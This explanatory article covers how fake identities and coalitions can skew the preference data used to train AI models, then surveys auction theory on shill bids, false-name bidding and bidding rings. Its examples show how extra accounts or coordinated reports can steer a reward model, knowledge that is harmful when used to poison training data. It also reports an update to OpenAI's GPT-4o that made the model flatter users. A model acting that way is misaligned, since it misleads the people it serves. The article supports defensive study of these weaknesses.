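# Fake identities and coalitions in the collective preference data that trains AI models

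## How collective preferences reach an AI model, and what counts as gaming them

Collective preference data record what many people or organisations want from an AI model, such as which of two answers they prefer, which rules they think the model should follow, or how they would score a given reply. AI developers use these data to shape chatbots after an earlier and much larger stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. Some people who supply the data want more influence than one person's share. A participant is a real person or organisation whose preferences the developer is collecting, and an identity is an account or name through which input arrives. One participant may use several identities, and several participants may agree beforehand on what to report.

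Economists and computer scientists have studied fake identities and coalitions in auctions and elections for decades. Their results bear on AI because a developer who combines many people's preferences into one model is making a collective choice. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that whom to ask, in what form, and how to combine the answers are questions for social choice, the theory of voting and collective decisions.

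### From a comparison to a reward model

The best-known channel is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, the developer collects human preferences and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how much people would like them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

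Suppose a labeler, a person who compares or rates answers for training, sees a question about a disputed tax law. Answer *a* sets out both sides and answer *b* gives an opinion. She picks *a*. Some interfaces let her record how strongly she prefers it, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly keep only the winner. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

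P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same number to both changes nothing.

The scores are unknown at the start, so the developer pools all the comparisons and finds the scores that would have made those choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If there is only one pair of answers and six of ten labelers choose *a*, the best-fitting scores make the probability of choosing *a* 0.6, which means that r_a exceeds r_b by the natural logarithm of 6/4, about 0.41. A real reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces one number, so votes on one pair also shift the scores of similar answers that nobody has compared.

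Lambert's version of the fitting formula runs over prompts, chosen answers and rejected answers, with no term for the labeler. Ten votes from one person therefore count as much as ten votes from ten people, unless the developer corrects for this before fitting. Conitzer and colleagues point to a related weakness in RLHF methods, which assume that everyone's choices reflect one true reward function plus noise. When labelers' preferences really differ, fitting aggregates them in an opaque way.

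Many labelers are paid workers recruited by data vendors. Lambert estimates that one human preference in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent. AI feedback has replaced much of the human work, but not all of it. Developers also collect preferences from ordinary users, who choose between two answers on the screen or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward signal built from users' thumbs votes. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, and that user feedback had likely amplified it because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Although nobody had tried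 to manipulate the model, the episode is good evidence that clicks by the public can affect a model's behaviour. It doesn't show how many clicks a manipulator would need.

### From a public statement to a constitution

In AI training, a constitution is a written list of principles that developers use to train a model's behaviour. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a language model does the labeler's job. Given a prompt and two answers, it picks the answer that better fits a given principle. These picks train a reward model, and the rest of RLHF is unchanged. A vote on a principle can therefore have more influence than a vote on an answer, because the model can use the same principle to decide many comparisons, while a labeler's choice decides only one.

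In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a constitution, or list of rules, drawn from public proposals. They asked roughly 1,000 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and to vote on one another's proposals through Polis, an online consultation platform. Moderators removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive proposals. To enter the constitution, a remaining proposal needed enough agreement across the opinion groups that the software found among the voters. The researchers then merged overlapping proposals and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They acknowledged that the selection rule, the merging and the rewording all left room for their own judgment.

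Companies keep more of that judgment for themselves when they write the rules for their commercial models. Anthropic wrote the constitution it published in January 2026, seeking feedback from outside experts but holding no public vote. Claude models use the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI has used some public input. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each of a set of prompts. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and set the rest aside.

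### From an organisation's reward model to a shared model

Participants can also be organisations. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that trains one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city, because a separate model for each would cost too much. A children's hospital, for example, might submit a reward model that gives high scores to plain, reassuring explanations, and report how many people share that preference. The provider weights each reward model by the reported number of people, adds them up, and trains the shared model to earn a high total while staying fairly close to its starting point.

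The hospital can falsify both reports. If it mildly likes terse answers, it can claim to place no value on them, which pulls the shared model further toward its own preferences. It can also overstate its size, which amounts to inventing members. Sun and colleagues proved that, without payments, honest reporting is not a group's best policy under most circumstances. Their remedy extends the VCG mechanism, a rule from auction theory that charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. They present this as a potential market and tested it in experiments with real language models. Comparisons and thumbs votes, by contrast, are already used in commercial products.

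### Four ways to distort a vote of ten people

Ten people are deciding how a chatbot should handle questions about a disputed tax law. Six want it to set out both sides, and four want it to give an opinion. If the developer follows the majority, the chatbot will set out both sides.

*Misreporting* means stating a preference other than one's own. It doesn't help in this two-way vote, since a person who wants the opinion and votes against it can only make that outcome less likely. It can help with a different ballot. Suppose each person rates from 0 to 10 how readily the chatbot should give opinions, and the developer uses the average. Six people honestly write 3 and four honestly write 7, for an average of 4.6. If one of the four writes 10 instead, the average rises to 4.9, closer to the 7 she wants.

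*Sybil identities* are extra identities controlled by a participant who already has one, or by an outsider who should have none. Suppose one of the four participants who favor giving an opinion opens three more accounts. The majority vote becomes seven to six in their favor, though each of the thirteen ballots looks normal on its own. The Bradley-Terry estimate of the probability that people prefer the balanced answer falls from 0.60 to 6/13, about 0.46.

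A *coalition* is a group of real participants who coordinate their reports. If all four supporters of opinions write 10 on the rating form, the average rises to 5.8. They cannot win the majority vote by themselves, but they can pay two of the other six to switch and win six to four. An identity check would reveal nothing wrong, because every ballot belongs to a real person with a right to vote.

*Tampering* with stored data needs no participant. Someone with access to the database changes two votes after the poll has closed. The tally is six to four, as it was after the bribe, but the remedies are different. No rule for combining votes can help once the stored votes have been changed, so the protection has to come from access controls, logs and backups.

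Tampering is a matter for ordinary computer security. From here on, the focus is on Sybil identities and coalitions, the two behaviours specific to collective data. Misreporting is still relevant because both build on it, as the formal definitions show.

### Strategyproof and false-name-proof rules

*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) defines a mechanism as anything that takes submitted preferences, such as bids, ratings or votes, and produces an outcome. A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is false-name-proof if no participant ever gains by using more than one identity.

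In symbols, let *f* be the mechanism, *t* a participant's true preferences, *R* the reports of everybody else, and *u* the value she places on the outcome, less anything that she and her extra identities have to pay. Strategyproofness requires

u(f(t, R)) ≥ u(f(t′, R))

for every false report t′ and every R. False-name-proofness requires

u(f(t, R)) ≥ u(f(t₁, …, t_k, R))

for every number of identities *k* and every set of reports that she might file under them. With *k* equal to 1 the second condition turns into the first. That is why, as Conitzer and Yokoo note, the usual formal definition of false-name-proofness implies strategyproofness. Coalitions have a similar relation to misreporting. A lone misreporter is a coalition with one member, so a group-strategyproof rule, one that no coalition can exploit by misreporting, has to be strategyproof as well.

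A strategyproof voting rule can still be vulnerable to fake identities. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, but it fails when people can vote more than once. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, one voter prefers A and two prefer B. The first voter creates two additional identities, and A wins by three votes to two. With enough accounts, she can outvote any number of honest voters.

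RLHF often falls short of even the weaker standard. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two recent methods for learning from people with diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, make the result arbitrarily bad. In the example behind the proof, one labeler disagrees strongly with all the others. She gains a large influence over the trained model by claiming an intense preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including her, cares about. This worst case arises in a simplified setting and does not show how much damage one labeler does in a typical dataset.

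### Where the term "Sybil attack" comes from

The term "Sybil attack" comes from research on computer networks. *The Sybil Attack*, a short 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, credits it to Brian Zill. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central server. These systems store copies of the same file on several machines to guard against loss, but the copies give no protection if one hostile machine is posing as all of them.

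Douceur asked whether the members of such a network could detect impostors by themselves. Members could set every newcomer a task that uses up scarce resources, such as a computational puzzle, but an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member could still pass as ten members. If the network tests newcomers one after another instead of all at once, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each test and create as many identities as it likes. Members could also vouch for newcomers, but if the word of *q* existing members is enough to admit someone, *q* colluding members can admit an unlimited number of fake identities. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically central authority to certify identities, except under assumptions about equal resources and perfect coordination that no large system can meet.

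An AI developer is better placed to prevent fake identities than a peer-to-peer network, because it can act as the central authority that checks identities or hire one. Huang and colleagues recruited through the survey company PureSpectrum and relied on it to know who its panellists were. Douceur warned that a system that relies on someone else's identity check, as this study did, is vulnerable when that check changes. Open channels often have only a weak check. Many web services require only a valid email address, as Conitzer and Yokoo observed, and people strongly dislike handing over identifying documents.

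### Who would do this, and for what

A political group wants the model's answers on contested subjects to favour its views. It can easily form a coalition from its real supporters, and a public consultation gives it a chance to write a principle instead of winning comparisons one at a time. In OpenAI's survey, participants' views differed from the company's rules mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, all subjects on which organised groups have strong views.

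A firm promoting its product needs to change only the answers to people who ask what to buy. A few dozen accounts may have a large effect on the results for prompts that attract few honest votes.

Paid labelers may have no opinion about the model. A worker paid by the task can earn more by clicking quickly, letting a chatbot choose, or opening a second account to take on more tasks. Random clicks mostly add noise. But if many workers adopt the same shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, their errors push the reward model in one direction, much as a coalition would, even without coordination. A vendor that is short of labelers also has a reason to count one person twice. Lambert reports that data companies repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

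The organiser has much legitimate control over the process. It picks the prompts or the first statements, moderates, and decides which results to adopt. The organiser can use this control openly without committing a Sybil attack, but its staff or contractors commit one if they vote while posing as members of the public, much as a seller places a shill bid to raise the price in his own auction. Identity checks offer little protection against this because the organiser runs them.

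## False bidders in auctions, and auction rules that remove the gain

### Shill bids and dishonest auctioneers

A shill bid is one that a seller places on his own item, or has a friend place, to raise the price. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two real bidders offer $90 and $60 for a painting, so it should sell for $60. If the seller adds a bid of $85 under an invented name, it sells for $85. If he adds a bid of $95 instead, he wins his own painting and earns nothing.

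In an ascending auction, bidders raise the price openly until only one remains. The seller can use a fake bidder to keep raising the price after the last real rival drops out, say at $60. But he doesn't know the most the remaining bidder will pay, so each further raise risks losing the sale.

A shill bid placed before the real bidding starts affects the price in the same way as a secret reserve, a minimum price that the seller doesn't disclose. With a secret reserve of $85, the painting also goes to the $90 bidder for $85, and it stays unsold if nobody offers that much. But the seller can adjust a shill bid during the auction, whereas he has to fix a reserve in advance. A shill bid also makes it look as if other people want the item, which matters when bidders judge its worth partly by one another's interest.

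*eBay's Proxy Bidding: A License to Shill* (Engelberg and Williams, 2009) describes how a dishonest seller could exploit eBay's bidding software. A bidder enters her maximum, and the software bids for her, keeping the price one step above the next-highest bid. When a fake bid comes within a step of her maximum, the price stops at her maximum, less than a full step above the fake bid. The seller then knows her maximum and stops bidding. *Cyber-Shilling in Automobile Auctions* (Grether, Porter and Shum, 2015) reports a field experiment with an online used-car auction company, which varied the amounts by which bidders could raise the price. In Texas, a small but prominent group of buyers and sellers behaved as if sellers were bidding on their own cars. The New York auctions showed no such pattern. This evidence is indirect, because researchers infer shilling from bidding patterns, and a careful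 shill can bid like anyone else.

An auctioneer who controls the records doesn't need a fake account to raise the price. In the sealed auction for the painting, he can open the bids of $90 and $60 and tell the winner that the second-highest was $89. She sees only her own bid and the price, so she can't tell. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) defines an auction as credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules, even when he could break them in any way that no single bidder would detect. A sealed first-price auction is credible because the winner pays exactly what she bid, but it isn't strategyproof, because bidders gain by offering less than the item is worth to them. Akbarpour and Li proved that, under standard assumptions about bidders' values, no revenue-maximising auction of a single item can be at once strategyproof, credible and limited to one sealed round.

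The ascending auction takes more than one round but keeps the other two properties, provided that the seller sets the right reserve price. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. The best reserve is then $50. If the last rival drops out at $60, the remaining bidder's value lies between $60 and $100. If a fake bidder pushed the price to $70, the remaining bidder would accept it three times in four, so the seller would receive $52.50 on average, less than the $60 already on offer. Without a reserve, the seller could gain from a fake bid. If the last rival dropped out at $20, the remaining bidder would accept a price of $50 five times in eight, so the seller would receive $31.25 on average instead of $20.

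Most people who contribute preference data are like bidders in a sealed-bid auction. They know their own answers and perhaps the published result, but they have to trust the organiser about other people's answers and how all the answers were combined.

### How the VCG mechanism sets prices

A buyer gains nothing by bidding under extra names in a second-price auction for one item, since another bid can only raise what she pays. She can gain a lot when several items are on sale. In a combinatorial auction, bidders name prices for packages as well as single items. This is useful when items are complementary, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, like a left and a right shoe.

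Under the VCG mechanism, the standard rule for such sales, the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. The loss for which he charges each winner is the difference between two totals:

payment = (the most the others could have had without her) − (what the others get now)

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with three bidders. The first offers $7 for one item, the second offers $7 for another, and the third offers $12 for the pair but nothing for either alone. The first two win because their bids total $14, which is more than $12. Each winner pays the amount by which her presence reduces the value the other bidders receive. The others could have had $12 of value without the first bidder but have $7 with her, so she pays $5. The second bidder also pays $5, by the same calculation.

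A bidder with one name does best by bidding her true values because her payment isn't calculated from her own bid. Her gain is her value for what she wins, plus the value that the others get, minus an amount that she can't influence. She therefore wants the auctioneer to maximize the true total value, and he does so if she bids her true values. This reasoning assumes that the other bidders are different people.

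### One bidder under two names

Conitzer and Yokoo give an example with two items, A and B, that two bidders want only as a pair. Bob offers $100 for the pair, and Alice values it at $80. If both bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $80.

Alice instead registers two email addresses and bids $80 for A under one and $80 for B under the other. The auctioneer sees three bidders and gives the items to Alice's two identities, because their bids total $160 and Bob's bid is $100. Without the identity that won A, Bob would have won the pair and the other bidders would have received $100 of value. With it, they receive $80, the amount Alice's other identity bid for B. The identity that won A therefore pays the $20 difference, and the other identity pays $20 by the same calculation. Alice pays $40 in total for a pair that she values at $80 and Bob values at $100. The seller's income falls from $80 to $40.

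Lying under one name would not have worked. If Alice had claimed that the pair was worth $160 to her, she would have won it and paid $100, a loss of $20. When she uses two names, the auction counts each name's bid as another bidder's welfare, which lowers the price the other name pays. If she had bid $100 under each name, she would have won both items for nothing.

The trick can also lose Alice money. If Bob had offered $150, her two bids of $80 would still have won, but each identity would have paid $70, for a total of $140 for a pair worth $80 to her. With these bids she gains only if Bob offers less than $120, so she needs some idea of what he will bid. A false-name-proof rule has to remove even gains that depend on guessing other bids correctly.

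A bidder who would have won anyway can also use false names to pay less. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) describes a bidder who values one item at $6, another at $5 and the pair at $11, against a rival who offers $8 for the pair. She wins both under her own name and pays $8. If she splits her bid between two names, she still wins both but pays $3 for one and $2 for the other, so the seller receives $3 less.

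Yokoo describes false-name bidding as a very restricted form of collusion, equivalent to paying people with no interest in the auction to bid on one's behalf. Bidding rings, in which real rivals cooperate, are a separate problem, and a rule that stops one may not stop the other. For example, a seller could fix a price and draw the winner at random from everyone willing to pay it. Yokoo and colleagues point out that this lottery is group-strategyproof, but a bidder who enters under ten names gets ten chances to win.

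### Abandoning an identity after it wins

A bidder can benefit from a false identity even if she never pays for what it wins. In another of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, Bob again offers $100 for A and B together, Dave offers $40 for A, and Carol values B at $20. If Carol bids honestly, she loses, because she and Dave together offer only $60. She also can't gain by bidding under two names if she honours both bids.

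So Carol bids $60 for B under one name and $100 for A under another. Both identities win, and the one holding A owes $40 while the one holding B owes nothing. Carol then abandons the email account she used to win A. She never pays for A or collects it, and she keeps B for free. Without the fake bid on A, B would have cost her $60, the difference between Bob's $100 and Dave's $40.

Guo and Conitzer (2012), in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal*, extend false-name-proofness to cover bidders who bid under false names and then withdraw some of those bids. Their stronger condition is equivalent to ordinary false-name-proofness plus a requirement that no honest bidder gains when another bidder joins. They note that bidders have withdrawn winning bids in real auctions, including the US government's sales of radio spectrum.

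Guo and Conitzer find fault with two practical remedies. The auctioneer could demand a deposit, but a small one may not deter manipulators and a large one may keep honest bidders away. The auctioneer could also rerun the auction whenever a winner disappears, but this may leave honest winners worse off through no fault of their own. It would also let a manipulator enter many bids, learn from the result what the others offered, and then withdraw every bid except the one that does best against them.

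### Why complementary items cause the trouble

Alice's two identities harm Bob by acting together. Her bid on A wins only because her other identity bids $80 on B, and vice versa. VCG charges each identity for the harm it adds given the other's bid. When items are complementary, these separate charges can add up to much less than the joint harm.

Yokoo and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let U(Y) be the highest total value available from a set Y of real rivals, and compare two identities, 1 and 2, with a single identity that reports the sum of their values. Splitting the bid changes the total payment by

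U(Y with 1) + U(Y with 2) − U(Y) − U(Y with 1 and 2)

With Bob as the only rival, this is 100 + 100 − 100 − 160 = −60. Alice pays a total of $40 using two names, $60 less than the $100 she would pay using one name to make the same claims.

Suppose instead that Bob would pay $60 for either item alone and $100 for both, so the second item is worth less to him than the first. Each of Alice's identities, added alone, wins one item with a bid of $80 and leaves Bob the other, which he values at $60. The formula gives 140 + 140 − 100 − 160 = +20, so splitting the bid now costs Alice $20 more.

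VCG is false-name-proof whenever this quantity can never be negative, as Yokoo and colleagues proved. A sufficient condition is that the total surplus is submodular. In symbols, for every group of bidders N and any two sets of items S and T,

V(N, S) + V(N, T) ≥ V(N, S ∪ T) + V(N, S ∩ T)

where V is the highest total value that the group can get from the items. Roughly, an extra item adds less value when there are more items already. Bob's original bid breaks the condition: A alone and B alone are worth nothing to him, and the pair is worth $100. Sales of identical units, in which each further unit is worth the same as the last or less, satisfy it. Conitzer and Yokoo consider the condition of limited use, because complementary items are often the reason for holding a combinatorial auction at all.

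Yokoo and colleagues proved that, without such a restriction, no false-name-proof combinatorial auction is always efficient. An efficient auction gives the items to the bidders who together value them most. The argument uses three imaginary auctions, and Bob offers $100 for the pair in each.

If one person offers $80 for A and another offers $80 for B, an efficient rule gives them the items. Each would still have won with any bid above $20, so a strategyproof rule can't charge either of them more than $20. Now suppose a single bidder takes their place and values each item at $80 and the pair at $160. She could pose as the two people and pay at most $40, so a false-name-proof rule can't charge her more than $40 when she uses her own name. If the single bidder instead values each item at $40 and the pair at $80, efficiency requires that Bob wins. But she can claim to value the items at $80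 each, win both, and pay at most $40. She gains at least $40 by lying, so the rule isn't strategyproof and therefore isn't false-name-proof.

The proof applies to any payment rule, so adjusting VCG's prices can't solve the problem. An auctioneer who wants to rule out any gain from false names has to accept that the items won't always go to the bidders who value them most.

### Selling everything together, or almost everything

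The simplest safe rule is the Set mechanism, in which the auctioneer sells all the items as one bundle in a second-price auction. There is only one winner, and additional bids can only raise her price. But if one bidder wants half the items and another wants the other half, one of them gets nothing.

The Minimal Bundle mechanism reduces this waste. A bundle is minimal for a bidder if removing any item from it would lower its value to her. The bidder with the highest valuation receives her minimal bundle instead of the whole catalogue. The next-highest bidder whose minimal bundle doesn't overlap with it receives hers, and so on down the list. Each winner pays the highest value that any other bidder places on a minimal bundle overlapping with her own. Conitzer and Yokoo illustrate the rule with four items and five bidders:

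| Bidder | Wants | Offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | $100 | wins, pays $70 |
| 2 | C and D | $80 | wins, pays $70 |
| 3 | B and D | $70 | loses |
| 4 | C | $60 | loses |
| 5 | A | $50 | loses |

Bidder 1 takes A and B. Her bundle overlaps with those of bidder 3, who offers $70, and bidder 5, who offers $50, so she pays the higher offer, $70. Bidder 2's bundle doesn't overlap with hers, so he takes C and D. He also pays $70, because bidder 3 wants D. The winners' values come to $180, the highest total possible with these bids. Under the Set mechanism, bidder 1 would have taken all four items for $80, and the total would have been $100.

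If bidder 1 bid for A and B under separate names, as Alice did, she would pay $50 for A and $70 for B, or $120 in all. Under this rule, a bidder who buys a bundle under one name pays only the price of its more expensive part, while separate identities pay for both parts.

The improvement depends on bidders having no use for some of the items. Guo and Conitzer observe that most bidders would get at least slightly more value from a larger bundle, so the minimal bundle is usually the full set of items and the rule usually gives the same result as the Set mechanism.

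Another approach uses reserve prices to decide whether to sell items together or separately. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) introduces one such method, the Leveled Division Set protocol. In a two-item version, each item might have a reserve price of $50. If anyone values the pair at $100 or more, the auctioneer sells it as a bundle to the highest bidder. Otherwise he sells the items separately, for at least $50 each. A bidder who bought both under two names would pay at least $100, so she could not undercut the bundle price. In the paper's simulations, the protocol produced more total value than always selling the items as one bundle.

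Extending such rules to bidders who would accept any of several bundles is harder. *False-name-proof Combinatorial Auction Design via Single-minded Decomposition* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues) starts from an auction that is safe when each bidder is single-minded, meaning that she wants one particular bundle. It then treats a bidder with several acceptable bundles as several single-minded bidders when setting other bidders' prices. The resulting auction is false-name-proof if no price in the original auction ever falls when another bidder joins. The paper shows that this property also protects against abandoned identities. VCG lacks it, since in Carol's case a fake bid on A cut the price of B from $60 to zero.

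### A test for false-name-proof allocation rules

An auction has an allocation rule, which decides who gets what, and a payment rule, which sets the prices. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) proves that a suitable choice of prices can make an allocation rule safe against false bidders if and only if the rule satisfies weak monotonicity and sub-additivity.

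Weak monotonicity was already known to be the condition for strategyproofness. Suppose that reporting values *t* wins a bidder the bundle X, and reporting *t′* wins her X′. The condition is

t(X) − t(X′) ≥ t′(X) − t′(X′)

where t(X) is the value of X to someone with values *t*. In words, a person who truly has the values *t* must gain at least as much from getting X instead of X′ as a person who truly has the values *t′*. Otherwise no price difference between the two bundles could keep both of them honest.

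Sub-additivity deals with the extra names. It requires that a single bidder's losing offer for a bundle be no higher than the sum of the offers that would win the bundle in pieces under several identities. The efficient allocation rule fails this test in Alice's auction. An offer of $99 for the pair loses to Bob's $100. But when one identity bids $80 for B, an offer of $21 is enough to win A, and when one bids $80 for A, $21 is enough to win B. The offers needed to win the pieces therefore add up to $42, which is less than the losing offer of $99.

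Todo and colleagues applied the test to earlier work and found that two auction rules researchers had believed to be false-name-proof failed it. One of these, the Matsuo mechanism, is meant to detect fake bidders. It treats two winners as possible identities of one person if removing one would make the other lose.

In the example that breaks the mechanism, one bidder offers $10 for a pair of items, another offers $9 for the second item, and a woman bidding honestly offers $9 for the first. She and the other small bidder win together, but she would lose without him, so the auctioneer treats them as suspected fake bidders. She must now beat the $10 offer alone, and her $9 bid is too low. She then adds two fake identities, one bidding $2 for the first item and the other $8 for the second. The $8 bid could replace her real partner's if he disappeared, so she no longer appears to depend on him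 and is no longer a suspect. She gets the item for $2, and neither fake identity wins anything.

### The efficiency cost

*Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows that with *m* different items, no false-name-proof rule can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the highest possible total value for every set of bids. The result covers rules that use no randomness and treat all items alike. It also assumes that a bidder who is winning everything keeps winning everything if the seller adds an item that only she wants.

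The proof centers on an auction with two items. Bob offers $100 for both, a second bidder offers $99 for the first item, and a third offers $49 for the second. Suppose a safe rule let the $49 bid win. Then someone offering $99 for that item would also pay at most $49, since she could have bid $49 herself. Because the rule treats the items alike, two bidders who each offered $99 for a different item would both win and pay at most $49 each.

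Under these assumptions, a person who wants only the first item and values it at $99 would lose to Bob if he were the only other bidder. If the rule accepted the $49 bid, she could profit by using a second identity to bid $99 for the other item, because she would win both for at most $98. A safe rule therefore has to reject the $49 bid. It also can't let the $99 bidder win alone, because she could then profit by inventing the $49 bidder herself. So Bob gets both items, for a total value of $100 when $148 was available.

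The loss grows with the number of items. With nine items, Bob can face one bid of $99 and eight of $49, each for a different item. The rule still has to give him all nine, which yields a value of $100 out of a possible $491. As the bids approach $100 and $50, the share of the possible value that is achieved falls towards one fifth, or 2/(9 + 1).

Iwasaki and colleagues also designed an adaptive reserve price rule that reaches the bound for single-minded bidders. If the best offer for all the items is at least twice the second-best offer for a single item, the bidder who made the offer for everything normally wins all the items. Otherwise, the two best single-item bidders win one item each and the rest stay unsold. The table gives the guarantees that Iwasaki and colleagues calculated, along with Guo and Conitzer's findings on abandoned identities.

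| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best total | Safe if bidders abandon identities? |
|---|---|---|
| Set | 1/m | Yes |
| Minimal Bundle | 1/m for single-minded bidders, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Leveled Division Set, with a reserve above zero | 0 | No |
| Adaptive reserve price, for single-minded bidders only | 2/(m + 1) | No |

An auction rule with a worst-case guarantee of zero often does better than that. The Leveled Division Set protocol's guarantee is zero because a single bidder just below the reserve price gets nothing. The Minimal Bundle mechanism's guarantee is zero because of cases like the following. One bidder values a first item at $100, a second at $2, and the two together at $100. Another offers $99 for the first item. The first bidder faces prices of $99 and $0, so she gains most by taking the second item for free. Her rival would have to pay $100 for the first item, so it stays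 unsold. The auction realises $2 out of a possible $101, but only an unusual set of values produces this result.

Guo and Conitzer proved that, under a similar condition, the upper limit falls to 1/m if the rule must also withstand abandoned identities. By this measure, no safe auction can do better than selling everything in one bundle.

### Tolerating false names

These results led Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, to question whether auction rules should aim to secure honest bids. Auctioneers want honest bids because they help get the items to the bidders who value them most. If the rules that secure honesty waste most of the value, a rule that people can cheat may work better. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta therefore asked how much value VCG preserves when bidders do use false names.

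Their answer depends on how complementary the items are. They measure this with a number α, the largest factor by which holding more items can multiply the value that another item adds. If α is 1, holding more items never makes another one more valuable. In one of their examples, a telecoms firm called Dodgers values either of two broadband licences at $1 billion alone and both together at $8 billion. The first licence adds $1 billion and the second adds $7 billion, so α is 7.

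Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta proved that VCG achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the best total value at any Nash equilibrium, where no bidder could do better by changing only her own bids. One version of the theorem lets everyone use false names but assumes that the bids themselves respect the limit α and that nobody makes bids that risk a loss. Another lets one manipulator bid however she likes but assumes that everyone else bids honestly. The guarantee can't be much better, since in some cases VCG achieves at most 1/α of the best total value.

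The formula doesn't include the number of items, so when α is 2, VCG keeps at least a third of the possible value however many there are. With three hundred items, the Set mechanism can fall to one three-hundredth of the possible value, even if none of them are complementary. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta conclude that VCG remains the better choice for an auctioneer who wants to maximise total value.

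That conclusion depends on α being small. They argue that α often is small, for instance in sales of radio spectrum. But the guarantee doesn't cover Bob, who values a single item at nothing and the pair at $100, because no finite α describes him. The best argument for tolerating false-name bidding therefore doesn't apply to the standard example of it.

The licence auction also shows that a guarantee about total value doesn't cover how that value is divided. A second firm, Horizon, wants only one licence and values it at $4 billion. If everyone bids honestly, Dodgers wins both licences and pays $4 billion. If Horizon instead bids $8 billion for each licence under separate names, it wins both and pays $1 billion apiece. Total value falls from $8 billion to $4 billion, which is still well above the guaranteed eighth. But Horizon gains $2 billion, Dodgers misses out on a $4 billion gain, and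 the seller's income drops by $2 billion.

Designers of false-name-proof auctions require honest bidding under one name to be each bidder's best strategy, and seek the most total value they can get within that limit. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta instead maximise total value and accept that some bidders will profit from cheating. Their approach suits a seller who only needs the items to go to people who value them reasonably highly. It suits an organiser less well if he also wants to use the bids as a record of what people want, because the false bids stay in that record. It also relies on the risk that overbidding can be expensive, as it would have been for Alice if Bob had offered $150. A labeler who invents a second account to compare chatbot answers doesn't face that risk, because nobody charges her for the effect of her votes.

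## Coalitions of real bidders

In a bidding ring, the reverse of false-name bidding, several real bidders act as one so that the winner among them faces less competition and pays less. Hendricks, McAfee and Williams (2014) survey the research on rings in *Auctions and Bid Rigging* and note that such agreements are generally illegal in the United States, the European Union, China and many other countries.

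Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Ruth, $90 to Sam and $60 to Tom. In a second-price auction with honest bids, Ruth wins and pays $90. If Sam agrees not to bid, she pays $60, and the two can split the $30 the seller loses. A ring of Ruth and Tom would save nothing, because Sam's bid would still set the price. A ring gains only when it contains the two bidders with the highest values, so it has a reason to recruit every serious rival.

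### How a ring shares the gain

Ruth and Sam don't know each other's values at the start. They have to find out which of them should bid, and either might lie to get a better deal. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) describes a scheme, run by an organiser who isn't bidding, in which ring members do best by being honest about their values.

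1. The organiser pays each member a fixed sum.
2. Each member privately tells the organiser what the item is worth to her.
3. The member who names the highest value bids that amount in the auction, and the others stay out.
4. If she wins, she pays the seller. If the second-highest value named within the ring is above the auction price, she pays the organiser the difference.

Ruth names $100 and Sam names $90. Ruth wins the painting for $60 and gives the organiser $30, so she pays $90 in total, as she would have without the ring. She and Sam therefore have the same reason to be honest as bidders in an ordinary second-price auction. Their gain from the ring is the fixed sum, which they keep whatever they report. If all three values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and the seller sets no reserve price, this ring saves $8.33 per auction on average. The organiser can therefore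 pay Ruth and Sam about $4.17 each and break even in the long run.

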